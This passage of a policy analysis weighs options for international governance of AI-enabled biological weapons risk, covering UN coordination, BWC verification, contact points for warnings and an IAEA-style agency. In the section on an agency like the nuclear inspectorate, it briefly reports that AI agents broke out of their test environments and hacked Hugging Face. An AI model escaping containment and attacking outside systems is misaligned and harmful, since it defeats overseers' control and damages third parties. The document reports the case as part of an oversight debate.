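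China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it has also built its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Shortly before WAICO's launch, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its design with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They found that no established body combined an agenda centred on development with membership open to every state regardless of its political values. They also gave WAICO only one point out of five for having a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, although this low score does not favour the Chinese government.

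Forum shopping explains why several bodies discuss the same subject. It explains the gaps in responsibility less well, because few governments have tried hard to make any forum responsible for AI-designed pathogens.

### What governments want

The motives for the American position are understandable, since a global AI regulator would mostly regulate American companies and rival governments would have a say in its rules. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that about twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body in September 2026 without American support. But some of the problems in the table need much less than central control. For example, an agreed way to pass on a warning about a suspicious user would not regulate any model.

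Developing countries worry more about exclusion. According to Shearer and colleagues, China and several other countries called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between the treaty's members during the BWC protocol talks of the 1990s. Some governments wanted an international procedure to rule on refused exports, while others considered export licences a national responsibility. Shearer and colleagues think this disagreement may have delayed other parts of the protocol.

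The demand for access is reasonable, and Western AI initiatives offer these countries little. Guey and colleagues scored eight such initiatives from zero to two for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, and six received zero. Exporting governments also have reasonable concerns, because much of the technology is dual-use.

Governments divide along different lines on biological verification. Russia and China have long called for a legally binding protocol, which the United States has resisted since 2001. The EU favours verification as a long-term aim. In the meantime, several of its members have held voluntary peer reviews, in which foreign experts visit laboratories and discuss how the host country carries out the treaty.

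Governments risk little by supporting a protocol while none is likely to be agreed soon. Russia agreed with Britain and the United States in 1992 to open its biological sites to visits, but never opened the military ones. China wanted the Secretary-General's Mechanism to be as unintrusive as possible. European governments have been more willing to open laboratories, but they also run some of the export controls that developing countries resent.

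A body with authority over both AI and pathogens would therefore need several difficult concessions at once. The United States would have to accept international oversight of its companies, exporters would have to share more technology, and Russia and China would have to admit inspectors to sensitive sites. In a narrower forum, each government can pursue its own goals without making the concession others want from it.

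### Separate ministries and separate money

Governments do not always coordinate their own delegations. Raustiala and Victor found that environment ministries pushed for redistribution under the biodiversity convention while the same governments' trade ministries barely discussed it at the World Trade Organization. A similar split is likely over AI and pathogens, because health ministries lead at WHO, foreign and defence ministries handle the BWC, and technology ministries often follow AI.

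The evidence for this is mostly indirect. For example, none of the AI Panel's rapporteurs are WHO or UNODA staff. Separate ministries also cannot explain every inconsistency, because Trump's plan to use AI to enforce the BWC and Kratsios's rejection of international control of AI both came from the White House.

Small grants add to the separation. In Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025), the former UN official Jordan Ryan notes that three quarters of government grants to the UN system are for less than $1 million. A small grant can pay for a workshop on laboratory safety or a course on AI, but it is unlikely to pay for a permanent team that understands both.

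### Are mandates to blame for duplication?

Ryan blames much of the UN's waste on mandates, which governments keep adding without ending old ones. The number of new Assembly mandates without extra funding has quadrupled since 2000, and the AI Panel's mandate is one of them.

In *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* (2025), Eugene Chen, who writes the newsletter casquebleu, argues that mandates do not cause duplication. Most instruct the Secretary-General, who often has broad discretion over how the Secretariat carries them out. Chen thinks poor management and internal coordination are usually to blame when two offices do the same work. Old mandates also tend to lapse as governments replace them. An earlier review achieved little before it ended in 2008, partly because each mandate had defenders among governments and in the offices that depended on it.

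Chen is probably right about overlaps inside the Secretariat. The Secretary-General could, without a new resolution, tell UNODA and the technology office, ODET, to share what they learn about biological misuse of AI. But the argument does not extend to WHO or the BWC, whose members give them separate instructions. Better management also cannot close a gap in authority, because even a perfectly coordinated UN would have nobody with a standing right to inspect a suspected weapons laboratory.

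### The advantages and costs of division

The most obvious advantage of dividing responsibility is specialisation. Detecting an outbreak and judging whether a laboratory has a peaceful purpose require different skills, and few organisations would be good at both. Division also limits the damage from political disputes. When Russia took its 2022 complaint about Ukrainian laboratories to the BWC and the Security Council, WHO could go on dealing with disease in Ukraine.

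Separate institutions also provide some redundancy. The United States has left WHO but still belongs to the BWC, while Russia no longer takes part in the Global Partnership but remains in WHO. If one organisation did everything, a country that left it would lose contact with all of this work. The redundancy is limited. Diplomats at a BWC meeting can keep talking to a country that has left WHO, but they cannot replace WHO's disease surveillance.

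Keohane and Victor argue that separate institutions can adapt at different speeds and try different solutions. They warn against comparing these institutions with an ideal system that governments would never accept. A single agency that the United States, China and Russia could all support today might well be weaker than the current mix of institutions.

Alter and Raustiala warn that some goals "fall through the cracks" between mandates. The complexity of overlapping mandates also tends to favour rich countries, which can send experts to every meeting. It makes failure easier to excuse too, because after an attack, officials at WHO, members of the AI Panel and BWC diplomats could all truthfully say they had stayed within their mandates.

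Keohane and Victor judge a regime complex partly by its determinacy, or how readily people can tell what its rules require. The rules on AI and biology do badly on this test, since lawyers can still argue over whether the BWC or Resolution 1540 covers a model's weights. A company deciding whether to publish a biological design tool therefore cannot be sure what either requires.

The climate comparison may also be too encouraging. Cuts in emissions add up, so an agreement among some countries still does some good, though Keohane and Victor saw little reason to expect cuts fast enough to meet the usual targets. With an engineered pathogen, one laboratory in one poorly regulated country could harm everyone, so a patchwork that covers most laboratories and most AI companies could still miss the one that causes the harm. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, another case in their draft, is a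 closer comparison because the difficulty is stopping one or a few actors from going ahead alone.

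## Would a new agency or better links between existing bodies work?

Better links between existing bodies would solve some of these problems, and officials could set up several within months. These links would help the bodies share information, but would not give anyone a new right to test a model or enter a laboratory. A new agency could have such rights only if governments granted them by treaty. It would mostly inspect companies from the United States, which opposes international control of AI.

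The main proposals differ most in whose agreement they need.

| Proposal | Authority it needs | Who must agree | What it could fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | The Secretary-General's power to organise staff | The Secretary-General, and the Assembly if it needs new money | Weak coordination inside the Secretariat |
| Links between the AI Panel, WHO and the BWC | Existing mandates for informal contact | Their officials and experts; their members for anything formal | Slow exchange of scientific evidence |
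| National contact points for warnings | A decision by each government | Only the governments taking part | Warnings that never reach the right country |
| Global framework on AI risks | A political agreement | An Assembly majority, though it needs the United States and China to have much effect | Lack of common tests for models |
| International AI agency with inspectors | A new treaty | Every state it is to inspect | No international right to examine a developer |
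| Agreement on AI and biological weapons | A BWC decision, a protocol or a new treaty | Every BWC member for the first two; the states that join for a new treaty | Unclear duties over models and data |

### An AI office in the Secretariat

In 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body proposed a small AI office that would report to the Secretary-General and act as "glue" between the scientific panel, the policy dialogue and the agencies. One of its first jobs would be to get governments discussing risk thresholds for AI. Guterres fully supported the idea, according to the United Nations.

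Much of the office now exists as ODET, the Secretariat's technology office. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the first Global Dialogue, shows that ODET's head runs the Dialogue jointly with the heads of ITU and UNESCO.

A separate AI office would add little on pathogens if the UN built it as the Advisory Body described. The Advisory Body wanted the office to concentrate on civilian uses of AI. It suggested borrowing staff from ITU, UNESCO, the human rights office, the UN's trade and development bodies and its university, but did not mention WHO or UNODA.

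The Secretary-General could correct that without a vote by moving a biosecurity specialist from UNODA to ODET and asking WHO to lend another. Creating new posts would be harder because the Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the Assembly for budget decisions and the UN is cutting jobs. The Secretary-General could also use existing executive authority to set up the small team NTI has proposed for outbreaks of unknown origin. These decisions will fall to Guterres's successor, whom governments had not yet chosen in late November.

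### Linking the AI Panel, WHO and the BWC

Informal contact among the AI Panel, WHO and the BWC does not require anyone's permission. The Panel could ask WHO's advisers on dual-use research and the BWC's support unit to comment on a draft brief about biology. The Panel's Co-Chairs could then present the brief to BWC delegates at a side event in Geneva.

Formal links are harder to set up. WHO's constitution requires a two-thirds vote of its Assembly for any formal agreement with another intergovernmental organisation. A memorandum may be enough, since WHO has had one with the UN since 2011 that sets out how it would support an investigation of an alleged biological attack. The BWC has no organisation that could sign even a memorandum. Its members would have to invite the Panel by consensus, or wait until their proposed science body exists and let its scientists work with the Panel's.

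A government could also object that advising members of a weapons treaty breaks the Panel's non-military limit. A public brief on civilian models would avoid that objection, and BWC delegates could still read it.

These links would help with published science, but not with a warning from a company that suspects a customer of designing a pathogen. Such a warning would contain personal data and perhaps a dangerous design, so it should not go to forty scientists or a four-person treaty office.

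### Contact points for warnings

INHR, a non-profit group in Geneva, offers a better answer to that problem in its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which it circulated around the BWC's meetings that December. It recommends that each government name an official technical contact for other governments on AI and biology, and share information about threats.

Under the International Health Regulations, which cover the spread of disease, every state party keeps a focal point, a national contact that WHO can reach at any hour. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a company like Anthropic would alert the contact in its own country, who would call the contact in the user's country. Two governments could start now, and others could join later.

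Under this arrangement, nobody would have a duty to call, users can hide their location, and a government might suppress a warning about its own scientists. Even so, it is probably the best value of all the proposals, because it deals directly with a handover failure and each country would need little more than a few trained people and a secure line.

Most of the other recommendations concern national policy. INHR wants governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and have the most capable models tested, with harmless substitutes used where a real experiment might create something dangerous. It also wants governments to consider whether to limit open access to some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. It asks BWC members to consider a process for getting expert advice on AI.

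Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, including Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the United Services Institution of India, but no government did. Most of the international recommendations are for governments to "consider" or "investigate" things, which may be why such different organisations could all accept them.

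### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 Guterres went much further at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking governments to "develop within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework", with independent and credible oversight.

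allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he had in mind: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not afford all this. He also wanted countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

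He also made a weaker request, asking governments only to "begin discussions" on a framework, which a single meeting would satisfy. Meeting the stronger one requires an agreed text by about November 2027.

The published accounts of the Bridgetown speech do not mention pathogens. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres repeated the call at the Security Council the next day and warned that AI could amplify risks in the life sciences. Common testing could easily cover biological misuse, but someone would have to ask for it to be included.

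Governments that already wanted more oversight were receptive:

- **Barbados:** Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that participants wanted an international initiative to keep advanced models under human control. She also thought small countries should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, as a condition of sale.
- **France:** President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had now signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets.
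- **Finland:** its transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded an earlier Finnish-Norwegian appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric*.

That appeal was the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission used it to call for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body.

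China's response was warmer than might be expected, though vague. On 24 November its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). 尚 and 谭 report that he also wanted a widely agreed framework and standards, and said AI must stay under human control. But he warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers. Neither account reports that he backed the one-year deadline or independent oversight.

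The American position had been clear for months. In February the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, complained that forums like the Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But Helberg left room for working with allies on certain security threats, and an engineered pathogen is a strong candidate for such cooperation.

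The next Global Dialogue and the review of the Global Digital Compact are both due in 2027, which fits Guterres's deadline. In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* had already suggested that the Dialogue produce a roadmap, including a common framework, developed with the AI Panel's help, for testing advanced models. The Panel would have to be careful, because it is not allowed to prescribe policy.

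The Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote, but it would only be a recommendation. A general text is therefore plausible by late 2027. Independent oversight of American and Chinese laboratories seems implausible by then because neither government has offered it. The text might still be useful if it described a few biological tests precisely enough for a national regulator, or a ministry buying AI, to require them.

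Lack of attention to AI is no longer the obstacle. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council also has a new informal expert group on technology, which first met on 18 November (Global Issues). That group could probably hear a briefing on biological design tools without a vote.

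### An agency like the nuclear inspectorate

The UN AI Advisory Body considered a full international agency in 2024 but decided against recommending one. It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also worried that governments might act too late if they waited for a clear threat, so it suggested signs that might justify reconsidering: AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and hints of "superintelligence".

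The first sign has arguably appeared. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the AI Panel has described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. But none of the three signs fits biological misuse well. For example, a chatbot that helped an attacker improve a virus would still be under the attacker's control.

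The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for promising not to turn it into weapons. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the results with each country's accounts. The Advisory Body counted 182 states with full inspection agreements. It also saw clear limits to the analogy with AI. Nuclear work depends on particular materials, mostly under state control, and a weapon is expensive to build and hard to hide, whereas AI has none of these features.

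Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because inspectors could track it by counting advanced chips and visiting large data centres. This might work fairly well for the biggest general-purpose models, but it would work badly for biological design tools. Many of these tools need far less computing power than a leading chatbot, so inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss most of them. Users can also copy a published model for free.

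Deciding whom to inspect is a less familiar difficulty. The IAEA's full inspections are for countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to it. An AI agency would need to begin with the United States and China, whose position in AI is more like that of the nuclear powers than that of the countries that accept full inspections.

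Even an AI agency closely modelled on the IAEA would leave the worst gaps in place. National regulators, not the IAEA, license and shut down reactors, so a similar AI agency could not order a company to withdraw a model. Its experts would also have no right to inspect a laboratory growing viruses unless governments granted the inspection rights that the BWC's members have failed to agree on for decades. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil doubts that a single agency could handle such varied problems or reconcile such a divided membership. That seems right for pathogens, where an inspectorate for biology would do more than a general agency for AI.

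The Assembly could create an AI body by majority vote, as it created the UN Environment Programme in 1972. It could publish tests and examine models that companies volunteered, but it could gain a right to enter a data centre only with the consent of the country concerned, normally through a treaty. Governments also still have little interest in a new body. The G20's members, including China and Russia, have endorsed American-backed principles that encourage governments to avoid creating new regulatory agencies. Those principles concern national rules, but governments that don't want a new regulator at home are unlikely to want an international one.

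Civil aviation may be a more practical model. Government and industry experts write common safety standards through a UN agency, and countries enforce them by restricting access to their markets. Macron's proposal resembles this, and it would need only the buying countries to agree. A large market such as the EU could require biological testing even if the US government disagreed. But the threat of losing market access would matter little to a university group that gives its design tool away.

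### An agreement on AI and biological weapons

A narrower agreement could take one of three legal forms. The BWC's 2027 review conference could declare how the treaty applies to models and data, which would need consensus but no ratification. Members could negotiate a protocol, which would need both consensus and ratification. Or the Assembly could vote to start talks on a separate treaty, which would bind only the countries that joined.

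A majority vote is the easiest way to get a treaty adopted, but it may achieve the least. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. When decisions require consensus, however, even a large majority can fail. Global Issues reports that in November 2026 about 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to open negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

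Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a research organisation in Washington, Lewis says that a successful agreement needs parties who see the same threat, agree that it needs action, and are not too numerous. The Cuban missile crisis made the parties see the same threat from nuclear weapons. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and in August Lewis thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss its risks seriously. The UN has too many members to be the place to start.

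Lewis also objects that China might join talks mainly to slow American progress, and that biological weapons are hard to verify from a distance because so much of the equipment is ordinary. One of Lewis's examples is the American bombing of a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, which was based on satellite pictures and soil samples. The suspected weapon was a nerve agent, which is chemical rather than biological, but the case still shows the problem with remote evidence.

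Much of this argument is persuasive. The BWC's record supports Lewis's view of large negotiations, and American policy supports the claim that interest in formal agreements is low. But some of the argument dated quickly. Within a month of its publication, Washington and Beijing had held official talks on AI and announced a channel for AI incidents. Neither step explicitly covered biology, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that China will not talk.

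The claim that biological weapons are easy to make and hardly ever used is weaker. Lewis counts only two past uses, in a salad bar and a subway car. That leaves out Japan's biological attacks on China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Lewis is right that a contagious weapon may infect its owner's side, which is a good reason for a general not to use one, but that risk would not deter a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible. The risk also gives rival governments a common interest in preventing an engineered epidemic, since none could count on keeping it out of its own cities.

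Lewis would not let companies take part as equals, for fear of "turning negotiations into seminars". Governments can take advice from companies and still make the decisions themselves. The chemical industry helped negotiators work out inspections for the chemical weapons treaty, and AI companies know things about their models that no foreign ministry does.

Lewis and the people who want an agreement disagree less than it seems. Lewis also thinks governments should ask what supplements existing treaties like the BWC need, which is close to what INHR recommends. The endorsements from Chinese, Russian, Indian and American institutions suggest that experts in those countries already see some of the same danger, although a university centre cannot make commitments for its government.

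Supporters could also begin outside the UN. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the BWC to a much smaller conference in Geneva, and the General Assembly endorsed the resulting text that December. The United States and China could similarly draft a page on AI models and biological data and take it to the 2027 review conference, though any other BWC member there could still block it.
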